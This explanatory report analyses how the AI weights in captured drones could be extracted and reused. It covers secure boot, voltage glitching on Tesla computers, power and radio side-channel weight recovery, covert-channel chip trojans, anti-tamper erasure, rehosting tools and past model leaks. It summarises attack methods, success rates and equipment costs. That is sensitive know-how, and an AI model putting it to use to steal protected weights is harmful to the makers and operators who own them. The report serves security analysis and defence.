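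The loss can also be tiny. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) reports that 8-bit conversion lowered one detector's score by only 0.31 percentage points on a Jetson board. The loss can also vary between boards. In the *Quick Start Guide* from Ultralytics, the company that develops YOLO26, its smallest detector scored about 0.48 at full precision on all four Jetson boards tested, but between 0.43 and 0.46 after 8-bit conversion. The set of test images was very small, so the differences between boards are only a rough guide.

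A captor who copies an 8-bit file therefore has a model as good as the one on the captured aircraft. The developer also has the full-precision version and can convert it again for a different chip.

### The larger model

The developer may also have a much larger model than the captured one. Developers often make small, accurate networks by distillation, which means training them to imitate the outputs of a bigger network. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a general-purpose vision model with 6.7 billion parameters, which Meta distilled into a family of smaller ones. The smallest in the main series has 21.6 million parameters, about 310 times fewer.

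Capturing the small model does not give the captor the large one. *Lightweight Distillation of SAM 3 and DINOv3 for Edge-Deployable Individual-Level Livestock Monitoring* (2026) explains that its researchers did not distil the smallest DINOv3 model again because the result would at best be as good as the model they already had. The same reasoning applies to a captor, who can train any number of networks to imitate a drone's detector but cannot expect imitation alone to recover the larger model's capabilities. Meta has published its large model for anyone to download, but an arms manufacturer would normally keep its own at home.

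### The training data

A weights file is far too small to contain the images the model was trained on. Meta trained its small DINOv3 models on 1.689 billion images. At 32 bits per parameter, the 21.6-million-parameter model comes to about 0.4 bits per image, less than it takes to record one yes-or-no answer about each. A 3-megabyte detector is roughly the size of one photograph. The captor therefore lacks the training images, which makes the network much harder to update later.

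The weights do carry some traces of the training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used weights to find a substitute for training data they did not have. They had a language model's weights from before and after it was further trained to sort news articles into four categories. The difference between the two shows the direction in which that training moved the model. Their program had the finished model label unrelated Wikipedia passages, then picked 1,000 that together would push the original weights in the same direction. A model trained on those passages sorted 80 percent of articles correctly, compared with 65 percent for one trained on randomly chosen passages and 88 percent for one trained on the real data.

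*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used a similar comparison to estimate how much of each kind of text went into a model's further training. The estimates were off by about 5 percentage points on average for one model and 10 for another.

Both methods need the model as it was before the further training. A captor might have it if the drone's maker started from a public detector and the captor recognised which one. Neither paper tested a detector, though, and the methods recover only a usable stand-in for the original data or a rough list of what went into it.

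### Code and experiments

The training code also stays behind. It determines how the data is selected and altered, what the loss function rewards, and how fast the weights change at each stage. Meta's researchers began with about 17 billion images from Instagram and kept a tenth of them, chosen to cover many subjects evenly. They then added some public datasets and images similar to those in selected research collections. In a shorter trial, a model trained on the unselected images scored 70.1 percent on a test of recognising species, and one trained on the final mixture scored 87.0 percent. The weights reflect the benefit of this selection, but nobody could work out the procedure by reading them.

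The researchers also had to fix a fault that appeared during training. After about 200,000 training steps, the large model kept improving at naming what was in a picture but got worse at marking where each object was. They added a term to the loss function that keeps the similarities between different patches of an image close to those in an earlier version of the model. They also had to find out which earlier version to use. Versions from 100,000 and 200,000 steps worked about equally well, but one from a million steps made the results worse. A competitor who had only the finished weights would see none of this, and could lose months to the same fault when training its own large model. Meta published the explanation, but a military developer would have little reason to do so.

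The few companies for which figures exist spent most of their computing budget for research and development on work other than final training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training of released models took 9.6 percent of this budget at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. Announced training costs can therefore be misleading. DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million for training its V3 model left out earlier research and experiments, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

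A captor gets the best result of all that searching just by extracting the weights. But a list of what didn't work would be more useful to someone building the next model. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the leaders can skip many experiments by learning what worked elsewhere, which would let them spend a larger share on final training. MiniMax's figure fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle it.

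### Algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "algorithmic insights" to mean new techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. The term covers methods for cleaning data, training models and making a finished model run faster, but not the weights or the raw data.

Such insights are harder to guard than a file, and some of the most valuable are short enough to pass on in a conversation at a party. The experts RAND consulted rated spying through people and exploiting staff mistakes as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. RAND's recommendations for protecting weights include keeping them on servers and off laptops. A drone maker cannot follow that advice because it has to put the weights into every drone, but it can keep its researchers and their documents far from the front.

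Once the weights are readable, a captor can see the architecture and the number format, and so may well learn from a captured drone how its makers fitted a good detector onto a small chip. But a better way of choosing training pictures, or a trick that kept training stable, might leave no recognisable trace in the weights.

A thief can use stolen weights at once, without further research, but they are only one model. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model further using people's judgements of its answers. A rival who learned of this method before its publication would not have gained a model, but could have made each of its own language models much more useful.

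However, an insight is worth little to a thief who lacks the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, unless they can sell it to someone who has them. Insights also lose value when others discover them independently, which may take weeks or years. An army that needs working drones this month would gain more from the weights file, even if it doesn't know how to train a network, while a country with strong laboratories and a few years to spare might prefer the insight.

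## How hard is it to get the weights out of a captured device?

A drone maker has to put its model's weights in every unit, so it builds protections for them into the drone. Engineers use "extraction" to mean getting past those protections and recovering the weights in usable form. Extraction is the main obstacle for a copier, as alloys, machine tools and suppliers were for Tupolev, because copying the weights afterward takes seconds.

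Some manufacturers don't protect the software on their devices. Researchers have read out the complete software of entry-level consumer drones with cheap tools that anyone can buy, and the Molniya module was unencrypted too. Extracting the weights is harder when the manufacturer has tried to protect the model.

### The locks

While a drone is switched off, its weights are stored in a flash memory chip, which keeps data without power. A captor can copy the chip, but if the maker encrypted the weights, the captor can't read them without the key. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many to guess, so captors look for a place where the key or the decrypted weights are exposed. Encryption still leaves some things visible, such as the size of the file, which roughly indicates the size of the network.

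If captors could run their own program on the drone's computer, it could decrypt the weights just as the drone does and send them out. Verified start-up, often called secure boot, is meant to prevent this. The chip contains a small program that nobody can change after manufacture and a fingerprint of the certificate behind the maker's digital signature. When the computer is switched on, this program checks that the next program carries the signature, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. If a check fails, the computer stops.

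Verified start-up keeps unsigned software out, but signed software has bugs like any other. A captor who finds a serious one can take control of a computer that has passed every check. A bug in the small permanent program is worse for the maker, because no update can repair it.

Many chips also contain a root key, a random number unique to that chip, and a circuit that uses the key to encrypt and decrypt data without ever passing the key to a program. Captors who control all the software still can't copy the key, but they can feed data to the circuit and collect the results for as long as they have the device.

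The maker could also leave the key out of the drone and have the crew enter it before take-off, but the crew would then have to enter a long key. If they type a six-digit PIN and the drone computes the key from that alone, only a million keys are possible, and a computer that tests 1,000 a second can try them all in about 17 minutes.

However well the key is protected, the processor has to multiply by the unencrypted weights. In a simple design, these weights sit in the ordinary memory chips beside the processor. The chips lose their contents when the power goes off, but more slowly when they are cold. *AI Attacks AI*, by Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, lists among earlier attacks a 2021 experiment that recovered a model by freezing the memory of a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, but adds that the method does not transfer easily to other devices.

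A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the device's holder. In the usual version on phones and small computers, the operating system cannot read the protected part's memory. This works well against hostile software but less well against someone with a laboratory, who can attack the chip physically. Neural networks are also awkward to run there, because the protected part normally runs on the main processor, while a graphics processor does most of a network's arithmetic. The maker must either let the weights leave the protected part or run the network slowly inside it. A company that designs its own chip can avoid this choice by giving the circuit that runs the network its own protected memory.

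Weights that never leave protected memory can still leak information. Each multiplication draws power and gives off faint radio waves, and both depend slightly on the numbers being multiplied. Inferring secrets from these signals is called a side-channel attack.

### Tesla's driving computer

The driving computer in Tesla's cars resembles an AI drone in that it runs neural networks on camera images and strangers have physical access to it. Tesla used nearly all the locks described above, and several people have tried to break them and published their findings.

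CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), a talk announcement from the yearly congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, describes the best-known attempt. Researchers from the Technical University of Berlin gained full control of Tesla's Autopilot computer by very briefly disturbing its power supply, a method called voltage glitching. They could then extract any code and user data, as well as the unique key the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. Their tool cost about €600, according to Hackread's news story *Researchers Crack Tesla Autopilot with 'Elon Mode,' Access Critical Data*.

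Tesla had meanwhile introduced a newer computer, Hardware 4. *Glitching AP4*, slides from a talk by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues in the Berlin group, reports that much the same attack worked on it and that they met no new defences. The attack succeeded 292 times in 60,083 attempts, or about once in 206. Their equipment made 33 attempts a second, so a success came on average every six seconds. They tested only one chip, and that average excludes the trial and error needed to find the right settings beforehand.

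Hardware 4 also protects the weights from someone who controls the main computer. Tesla sends the car encrypted weights and a key to decrypt them, which is itself encrypted for that particular computer. A separate security processor decrypts the key, and the weights appear unencrypted only in protected memory belonging to the circuit that runs the network.

Kühnapfel's group did not report breaking into that protected memory. They list the weight key among the things a successful attacker can extract, because the security processor handled it in memory that its software could reach. The chip's root key, which stays inside dedicated hardware, seemed safe. Anyone with the weight key can decrypt the downloaded file on any computer without attacking the protected memory. However, the slides do not show any decrypted weights, so they are evidence that the key can be extracted but not that the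 group recovered a working copy of the model.

Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues (2025) presented their fault attacks on a connected electric car at a computer security conference, in *Three Glitches to Rule One Car*. An older Tesla computer was compromised by a different method. *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, Katze's talk at the CCC congress of December 2025, describes an unrepairable flaw in the permanent start-up program of Nvidia's Tegra X2 chip. The flaw affects every Tegra X2, including those in Tesla's Autopilot 2 and 2.5. Katze's original target was a headset rather than a car. In mid-2024 a friend had asked for help with the headset, which contained the same chip and had become nearly useless when its maker shut down the activation servers.

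The Jetson Orin in the Russian drones is a later Nvidia design, so Katze's result doesn't necessarily apply to it. The Tesla cases do show that small teams with cheap equipment have broken start-up protection on commercial chips, and that a new generation of hardware did not always stop them. People rarely give talks about failed attacks, so the published record makes extraction look easier than it is. However, an army that has broken into an enemy's module has good reason to keep that secret. The Berlin group expects such attacks to become harder and advises manufacturers to keep keys in hardware that uses them without revealing them.

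### Weights from power use and radio waves

A captor who can't get at either the key or the memory can still measure the chip's power use or radio emissions while it runs the network. A recording of one run is called a trace. The usual method, correlation power analysis, comes from the study of ciphers. The captor feeds in known inputs, predicts how power use should vary across them for each possible value of a weight, and keeps the value whose prediction best fits the traces. The captor then repeats this for the next weight.

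*Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) shows how well this can work under easy conditions. The researchers recovered one 32-bit weight exactly from a microcontroller, the kind of simple chip that runs a washing machine, with 99 percent success after 171 traces and 100 percent from 263 onward. But the network had only 67 weights, and they targeted the first, whose input the attacker chooses. They had also prepared with 50,000 traces of known weights on the same board. A captor would have to prepare on a different device of the same type, which would behave slightly differently.

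A Jetson is much harder to measure because it runs hundreds of calculations at once, and the others obscure the one an attacker is trying to measure. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked a Jetson Orin Nano, a small relative of the modules in the Russian drones. They modelled the power use of groups of calculations that share a weight, rather than one calculation at a time as in earlier work, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives two different figures for the average number of traces per weight, 300,000 and 100,000, but both are far below the millions needed in the previous attack on a Jetson. By combining several measurements from each trace, they recovered one weight from just over 10,000 traces.

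The smallest YOLO26 detector has 2.4 million parameters, so 288 weights would be about one in 8,300. Horvath and colleagues also chose inputs that made each weight easier to isolate, which a captor can do only in the first layer. They write that extracting every layer of a model remains challenging, mainly because of the computing required.

They also picked up weight-dependent signals from a desktop graphics card, a metre away and through glass. Using two million traces and assuming the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights, they ranked 5,106 candidates for the eighth. The correct value came first in one part of the network, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. They call this a proof of concept with limited practical use. An attack from a distance would matter more to someone spying on a working computer than to a captor, who can put a probe directly on the chip.

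*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* simulates such an attack from start to finish. Its researchers knew of no earlier attack that had recovered all the layers of a realistic trained model from a device like a camera or drone. They calculated the signals that a perfect instrument would record. Under these ideal conditions, a standard attack on the AES cipher needs fewer than ten traces, but 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly in a small image classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights.

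Weights are harder than cipher keys to recover from a chip's power use, for two reasons. First, rounding erases small amounts added to a large total, so two neighbouring values for a weight often produce the same running total and the same power use, and the attacker cannot tell which one was in the chip. Second, a cipher keeps scrambling its data, while a network reduces the variation in its data. Thousands of different pictures may produce nearly the same few numbers in a late layer, often zeros, and without variation the attacker has nothing to correlate with the power use.

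A copier does not need every weight exactly, though. Rounding also hides most small mistakes, and so does the common rule that a unit outputs zero when its sum is negative. With 5,000 simulated traces, the copy of the eight-layer classifier was as accurate as the original. An 11-layer network needed 20,000 traces, and 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer network, in an attempt that cost more than $5,000 in computing. The number of traces needed grew roughly exponentially with depth.

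Realistic noise makes the weights much harder to recover. The researchers estimated the noise from the earlier physical attack on a Jetson and simulated 12.24 million traces of EfficientNet-B0, a trained network. Recording that many traces would take about 34 hours at a hundred a second. They recovered 33.9 percent of the weights in the first layer and 1.74 percent in the second, where mistakes from the first had already spoiled the calculation. Earlier studies did better partly because they attacked networks with random weights or gave the attacker the correct values of all the preceding weights.

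The simulations in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* are good evidence that a captor cannot read a whole model off a chip's emissions just by buying better instruments. They are weaker evidence about drones, because the simulated networks used 16-bit numbers with rounding, while many small detectors use 8-bit whole numbers, which chips add without rounding. The network that Horvath and colleagues attacked also used 8-bit whole numbers. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* leaves open whether 8-bit models are easier to extract.

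A partial copy also has some value. When the researchers kept the layers they had recovered and trained the rest from scratch, each additional recovered layer reduced the number of labelled pictures they needed to match the original. A captor could save some training this way but would still need pictures of their own. Horvath and colleagues also point out that if the maker started from a public model and changed only a small set of weights, the captor has to recover only those weights.

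### Specialised chips and a leak built into the chip

All these attacks on weights assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture. Gupta and colleagues recovered most of that too. They ran a small digit-recognising network on a laboratory board loaded with NVDLA, an accelerator design that Nvidia publishes and also builds into its Jetson Xavier modules. Other networks, trained to read the power traces, identified the number, type and size of the layers with more than 95 percent accuracy. Their survey also lists an attack on Google's Edge TPU, a chip for running networks on small devices. It recovered the architecture but not the weights, and took about three hours per layer, which would be about six days for a network of 50 layers. A captor who has decrypted the file doesn't need any of this, since the architecture is normally stored with the weights.

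Most published defences against side-channel attacks require changes to the chip or its basic software, so they come too late for chips already sold. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents one that works on an unmodified Edge TPU. The method trains several versions of each layer, all about equally good, and picks one at random for every run. Ten layers with three versions each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, so the traces no longer come from one fixed set of weights. Accuracy changed by less than 1 percentage point. Resistance to measurement rose with the square of the number of versions, while the model's size and running time rose in proportion to that number. A drone with little spare computing power may not be able to run the larger, slower model.

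The method also gives no protection against someone who reads the memory, because all the versions are stored there and any of them works. Kurian and colleagues say they leave memory attacks and glitching to other defences. They write that earlier side-channel attacks recovered models with high accuracy, even from encrypted designs, while *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* finds that these attacks recovered only a small number of weights. Both can be true if the high accuracy refers only to the weights each attack targeted, which were seldom a whole network.

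*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) reports that even large models can leak within a few hours, but the attack works only if the chip's designer or the factory that made it has put a hidden circuit in the chip. The circuit adds one byte of the weights to each Wi-Fi transmission by altering a part of the signal that ordinary receivers discard, and the thief collects the bytes from nearby. At about 3,100 bytes a second, a 10-megabyte detector would leak in 56 minutes and a 22-megabyte classifier in just under two hours.

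Those are small models by current standards, and Barbaza and colleagues calculated the times from the transmission rate, assuming continuous fast Wi-Fi. With a weak signal, the thief would need up to nine repetitions to correct errors, which would take more than eight hours for the detector. Their test hardware was too small to hold an AI accelerator, so they supplied the weights from outside. The attack doesn't involve capturing the device and would help only an enemy who had corrupted the chip's manufacture, so it bears on whom a drone maker buys chips from.

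| Work | Target | What came out | Effort and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fillo and colleagues | Microcontroller, network of 67 weights | One weight, exactly | 171 to 263 traces after 50,000 for preparation; a small power-measurement board |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano, two-layer network | All 288 weights of the first layer | 100,000 to 300,000 traces on average; radio probe, amplifier and fast oscilloscope |
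| *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* | Simulated EfficientNet-B0 with realistic noise | 33.9 percent of the first layer's weights | 12.24 million simulated traces |
| Gupta and colleagues | Nvidia's NVDLA design on a laboratory board | Architecture, no weights | Power traces and trained classifiers |
| Barbaza and colleagues | Radio board with a hidden circuit | Whole models of up to 22 megabytes | Up to two hours per copy; a receiver within Wi-Fi range |
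| Kühnapfel and colleagues | Tesla Hardware 4 | Control of the computer, and access to the weight key | A success every six seconds on one chip; inexpensive electronics |

The easiest way to get a complete model is therefore to obtain the key or get past the start-up checks. A captor who has the key can decrypt every layer at once, however deep the network is.

### Erasure and anti-tamper policy

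A maker can also design a device to destroy its secrets after capture. Erasing a 32-byte key is enough, because the encrypted weights are useless without it. A switch in the casing can trigger the erasure when someone opens it, but the key must survive when the crew opens the casing to replace a camera. After a crash, the erasing circuit may be broken or have no power.

A cheaper arrangement keeps the key only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, so a crash that tears the battery loose erases the key. But a momentary loss of power in flight also erases it, and the drone goes on without its targeting software. If the battery survives the crash, the key stays in memory at least until the battery runs down.

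A strike drone's warhead usually destroys its computer, so captors mostly get drones whose warheads failed. Civilian companies face a milder risk from discarded computers. Tesla tells its workshops to follow a set disposal procedure for Autopilot computers, which could otherwise expose customers' data and the company's own information.

Armies call such measures anti-tamper, which the US Department of Defense defines as engineering intended to prevent or delay the exploitation of critical technology in both its own weapons and exported versions. In practice the aim is usually delay, since nobody can guarantee that a well-funded laboratory will never get in. Delay is worthwhile if the weapon is obsolete, or its owner has changed it, by the time the laboratory succeeds.

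For a captured radar or missile, this delay came on top of the years a copier needed to build factories. Copying weights adds little further delay. If the locks hold for eight months, the copier has the model after eight months and can put it on a thousand drones that same week if the drones are ready. The maker can shorten the stolen model's useful life by issuing new weights with a new key every two months, which would leave this copier four versions behind. That works only as long as each version takes eight months to extract. Once the copier has found a weakness in the design, extracting the weights from the next captured drone may take an afternoon, and the maker has to repair the design as well as replace the weights.

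### What many captured units add

Tupolev had three flyable bombers to copy, but an army facing drones may capture hundreds. If 3 percent of the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 came down more or less intact in Russian-held territory, Russia would have 300 to study.

Suppose that each captured unit yields its weights with chance p, and that the units are independent of one another. A single unit fails with chance 1 − p, and k units all fail with chance (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

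chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each captured unit independently has a probability p = 1 percent of yielding its weights, a captor with k = 300 units has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, chance of at least one success. One success is enough because all the drones in a batch carry the same weights. In general, a 95 percent chance takes about 3/p units, so a captor needs 29 units at p = 10 percent and about 3,000 at p = 0.1 percent. If each attempt costs $2,000 in laboratory time, the first success at p = 1 percent costs $200,000 on average.

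The formula fits failures that vary from one unit to the next. For example, a worker might forget to switch on encryption in one batch of modules, a technician might leave a test connection open, or an erasure circuit might break in the crash. Each new wreck is another chance to find such a failure. A maker that equips thousands of drones under wartime pressure will probably have some of these failures.

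Attempts on different units are not independent if they rely on a weakness in the design, because all the units share it. Suppose the captor's engineers think there is a 50 percent chance that the design has a flaw that opens 2 percent of units, and a 50 percent chance that it has none. The average chance per unit is 1 percent. But 300 units give only about a 50 percent chance of success, and 3,000 units give almost no more, because every attempt fails if the design has no flaw. Assuming independence can also make the chance of success look too low. Katze's flaw opens every Tegra X2, so one unit would have been as good as 300.

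The same formula applies to repeated attempts on one unit. On the Tesla chip, p was about 0.49 percent per attempt, so about 615 attempts, which take about 18 seconds, give a 95 percent chance of success. If the chip had destroyed its key after ten failed attempts, the chance per device would have been under 5 percent, and a captor would have needed about 62 devices for the same 95 percent chance. The counter would have to be in hardware, because the attack happens before any ordinary software is running. Measures like this make the number of captured units matter again.

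Extra units help in a way the formula leaves out, because engineers can ruin some of them while they learn. With a commodity chip, the practice units don't need to be captured. Engineers can buy the same Jetson module, load it with their own model and key, and practise until the method works before they touch the captured device. Fillo and colleagues assume this kind of preparation. Engineers copying a bomber had no such units to practise on.

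### Why a separate key for each device does not help much

Giving every drone its own key would prevent an attacker from using one drone's key to open another, but the attacker would only need to extract the weights from one drone, because the others carry the same weights. Tesla's design goes partway towards separate keys. Each car's computer receives the weight key encrypted for itself alone, but the weight key and the weights are the same in every car.

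The maker could go further and encrypt the weights with a different key for each drone. But every drone would still carry the same model, so the captor would need to succeed against only one of the hundreds to get it. To keep one success from exposing the model in every drone, the maker would have to put different weights in different drones, and even then any one set would satisfy a captor who wants a working detector.

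Separate keys are still useful for other reasons. They protect data that differs between drones, such as the maps and routes for a particular mission. They also protect the next version of the model. If all drones share one key and the maker reuses it, a captor who has it can read every later update from any wreck, even without breaking that drone's protections. If each drone has its own key and the maker changes the keys with each version, the captor has to break into another drone to read the new version.

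## Does a copied model work on other hardware?

Once a captor has readable weights, the next job is rehosting, which means running the extracted model on hardware other than the device it came from. A technician can do this at a desk, for example by having the copy draw boxes around trucks in a test video. Fielding the model in a weapon is a separate and longer job, because the copy has to work with a camera, an autopilot and an aircraft that its makers may never have tried it with. Laboratory tests and leaks show that rehosting is usually quick, but there is less evidence about fielding.

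### What the weights need around them

Someone copying a model needs the network's architecture as well as its weights. A decrypted file usually contains both, because most file formats store each layer's shape with its weights.

However, the file may name a calculation without containing the code for it. Developers mostly build networks with free toolkits such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which include the code for common types of layer. Someone who invents a new type has to write its code, which is often stored elsewhere in the drone's software. If the captor takes the weights without that code, the file's list of layers will include some that the captor has no code to run.

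The network also needs its images in a fixed format. A camera might deliver frames of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to a network that accepts only 640 by 640, so a small program converts every frame first. Engineers call this step preprocessing, and the weights do not contain its details.

| Preprocessing step | Common choices | Effect of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the colours | Red-green-blue, or blue-green-red | A red lorry reaches the network as a blue one |
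| Scale of the brightness values | 0 to 255, 0 to 1, or centred on zero | Inputs may be 255 times too large |
| Fitting a wide frame into a square | Squeezing it, or adding plain bars | Vehicles may look 1.8 times too tall for their width |

These choices give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. With a few hundred labelled pictures, a captor could try every combination in minutes and keep the one that finds the most vehicles. A detector may also propose many overlapping boxes for one truck, so another small program usually discards the duplicates and the boxes with low scores.

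The file may also run on only one kind of chip. Developers often compile a network to make it run faster, which means translating it into instructions for a particular processor. Nvidia's tool for this, TensorRT, merges some layers and rearranges weights. By default, the resulting file runs only on the type of graphics processor, and with the version of the software, that it was made for. A captor who buys the same Jetson module can run the compiled file as it is. But an army that cannot get that module, or that wants to use a different chip already fitted to its own drones, may have to turn the file back into an ordinary model, which can take a lot of work.

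### Recovering models from memory

A team led from the Georgia Institute of Technology has tested rehosting directly, as a method for accident investigators. After a self-driving car crashes, an investigator may need the exact network the car was running, and the maker may not hand it over. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents AiP, a program that works from a full copy of a computer's main memory and graphics card memory, taken while the model is running.

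The graphics memory holds the weights as long runs of unlabelled numbers. The toolkit records each layer's name, shape and the address of its numbers in main memory. AiP finds the record for the whole network, follows it to each layer, and checks that the layer's address leads to a run of numbers of the right length. It then creates an empty network of the same shape on the investigator's computer and fills in the weights.

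The researchers tested AiP on 30 models, the largest with 94.6 million weights. They used five kinds of network, each built in three versions of PyTorch and three of TensorFlow. AiP recovered every weight in all 30, taking between 74 seconds and nearly six hours. The originals ran on a Linux computer and the copies on a Windows computer with a slower Nvidia card, yet every copy matched its original's accuracy to a tenth of a percentage point.

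These were standard networks that classified small photographs, traffic signs and film reviews, and the toolkits already contained code for all their layers. Both computers also had Nvidia cards, so the experiment does not show how well a model works on another maker's chip. Wen and colleagues found that outputs differed more often after that kind of move. AiP solves part of the preprocessing problem because it can recover the last picture that reached the network. That picture shows the size and colour order the network expects, but not how the software produced it from the camera's raw signal.

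Commercial developers often write custom code for their networks, which makes a copied network harder to run on other hardware. Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues tested a program called ZEN in *Achieving Zen*, a paper for a February 2026 security conference. ZEN recovers an unknown model's code as well as its weights, then compares both with a library of public models to find the one the developers started from. The investigator installs that public model, and ZEN changes the model's code wherever the recovered code differs.

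The test covered seven public models and 14 modified versions of them. As a comparison, the researchers considered moving only the weights and architecture, using a common exchange format called ONNX. That was enough for all seven public models but only one of the modified ones, a detector whose developers had changed its training but not its layers. The other 13 could not run because ONNX needs a definition of every unusual layer. With the code recovered, all 21 models ran at practically their original performance. Only three small language models showed any difference, and their error scores, which were a little over 3, changed by at most 0.02.

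The amount of missing code varied widely. One modified detector, trained on pictures taken from drones, needed only 11 changes to the public model YOLOv5, while a version of YOLOv8 needed 406. Even the 11 would have been slow to find by hand, because only 342 of the program's 59,054 functions (separate blocks of code) belonged to the network.

The detector with 11 changes ran on a workstation with 64 gigabytes of memory, though the paper's scenario presents it as a drone's model. The researchers reran the copy on the same kind of machine. ZEN needs software written in Python with common toolkits, and it needs memory that the captor can read, so a trusted execution environment could stop it. Small devices often run compiled C++ programs instead. Oygenblik and colleagues discuss how to extend ZEN to those programs but have not done so.

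They also tested ZEN only on models whose public ancestors, or close relatives of those ancestors, were in its library. A network that an arms manufacturer designed from scratch would have no ancestor to find. They cite a survey in which at least 89 percent of participants relied heavily on open-source code, and the makers of cheap drones have the same reasons to rely on it. The code can reveal the ancestor even when the network has changed a great deal. In a further test, ZEN rated the similarity of YOLOv10's layout to YOLOv8's at only 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, but rated the similarity of its code at 0.92.

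A cheap security camera caused more trouble than any of these workstations. In *AI'll Be Watching You*, Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024) describe their work on several Wyze Cam models for the security company HiddenLayer. The network that detects people was stored inside a program library, in the chipmaker Ingenic's own format. On the newer cameras it needed Ingenic's accelerator, a circuit built to run neural networks. No emulator (software that imitates hardware) could replace that circuit, so the researchers could not run the network on a PC.

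Tracey and colleagues then wrote a program to run the model on the camera itself. The program returned detections but drew the boxes in the wrong places. The researchers do not give the cause, though an error in preparing the pictures or decoding the output seems likely. They got usable results by sending their pictures through the camera's own detection program instead.

An engineer notices at once when a bolt does not fit its hole, but a network given badly prepared pictures still returns boxes and scores. The copier discovers the mistake only by testing the network on pictures with known answers. A Jetson owner has more help than the HiddenLayer team had, since Nvidia sells the module openly and publishes its software and manuals. A military chip that nobody else can buy would be about as hard to work with as the camera, or harder.

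### Three leaks

Outsiders have also run models that their owners did not mean to release. Three leaks between 2022 and 2024 show how long it took to get such models running, in most cases for people working at home.

In October 2022 an intruder broke into the systems of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and its image models and much of its code appeared online. NovelAI had built those models from Stable Diffusion, a picture generator whose weights had been public since August. Hobbyists already had a free program for running Stable Diffusion on home graphics cards, and within days they were using it to run the leaked models.

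At first their pictures did not match the ones NovelAI produced from the same request. Stable Diffusion uses a second network to read the user's description, and NovelAI took that network's output from the second-to-last layer instead of the last. Nothing in the weights showed this. Users shared a reference picture and adjusted their settings until their own copies reproduced it. This is the preprocessing problem again, and they solved it in only a few days because they had a correct answer to compare with. If the captured drone still works, a captor can get correct answers the same way, by showing the same pictures to the drone and to the copy.

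Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which ran the smallest LLaMA model on an Apple laptop. He said he had written it in an evening. He cut the file from about 13 gigabytes to about 4 by rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4. Within days others had the model running on a Raspberry Pi, although very slowly.

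Gerganov had a head start because Meta had published a paper describing the architecture, along with code for running the model, and he had already written his own library for running networks on ordinary processors. He adapted the model within a week of the leak, but even a skilled programmer could need much longer to work out an undocumented one.

The last leak needed almost no adaptation. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded Miqu, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The files were already in the format used by the program llama.cpp, so anyone with enough memory could run the model the same day. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, soon confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of an old Mistral model with rounded parameters. He said Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's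 Llama 2, which explains why software for Llama models could run it. At 5 bits per parameter, it takes up at least 44 gigabytes, too much for a single home graphics card but manageable for a desktop computer with a lot of ordinary memory.

All three models had a published architecture or were based on one, and much of the necessary software existed before they leaked. None came from a locked device or in a file compiled for a single chip. After a leak, thousands of people also work on the same problem and share their solutions. An army that wants to keep a capture secret has only its own engineers, although they can use the free software that those people wrote.

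### Companies that build on published weights

By 2026 large companies were building products on weights that other companies had published. In November the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China released a report on American use of Chinese models. It covers Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products.

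Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with the Chinese developers and had paid them nothing. Evidently, their engineers did not need a contract with the developers to use the models on a large scale.

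*China's Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises*, a Yicai Global opinion article that promotes the Chinese approach, carries a similar account from an e-commerce business that downloaded Qwen and Kimi and ran them on its own servers. The Chinese army also wants models that work without their makers. IANS reports that, for one project, the army asked for models from four Chinese firms on a network with no internet connection.

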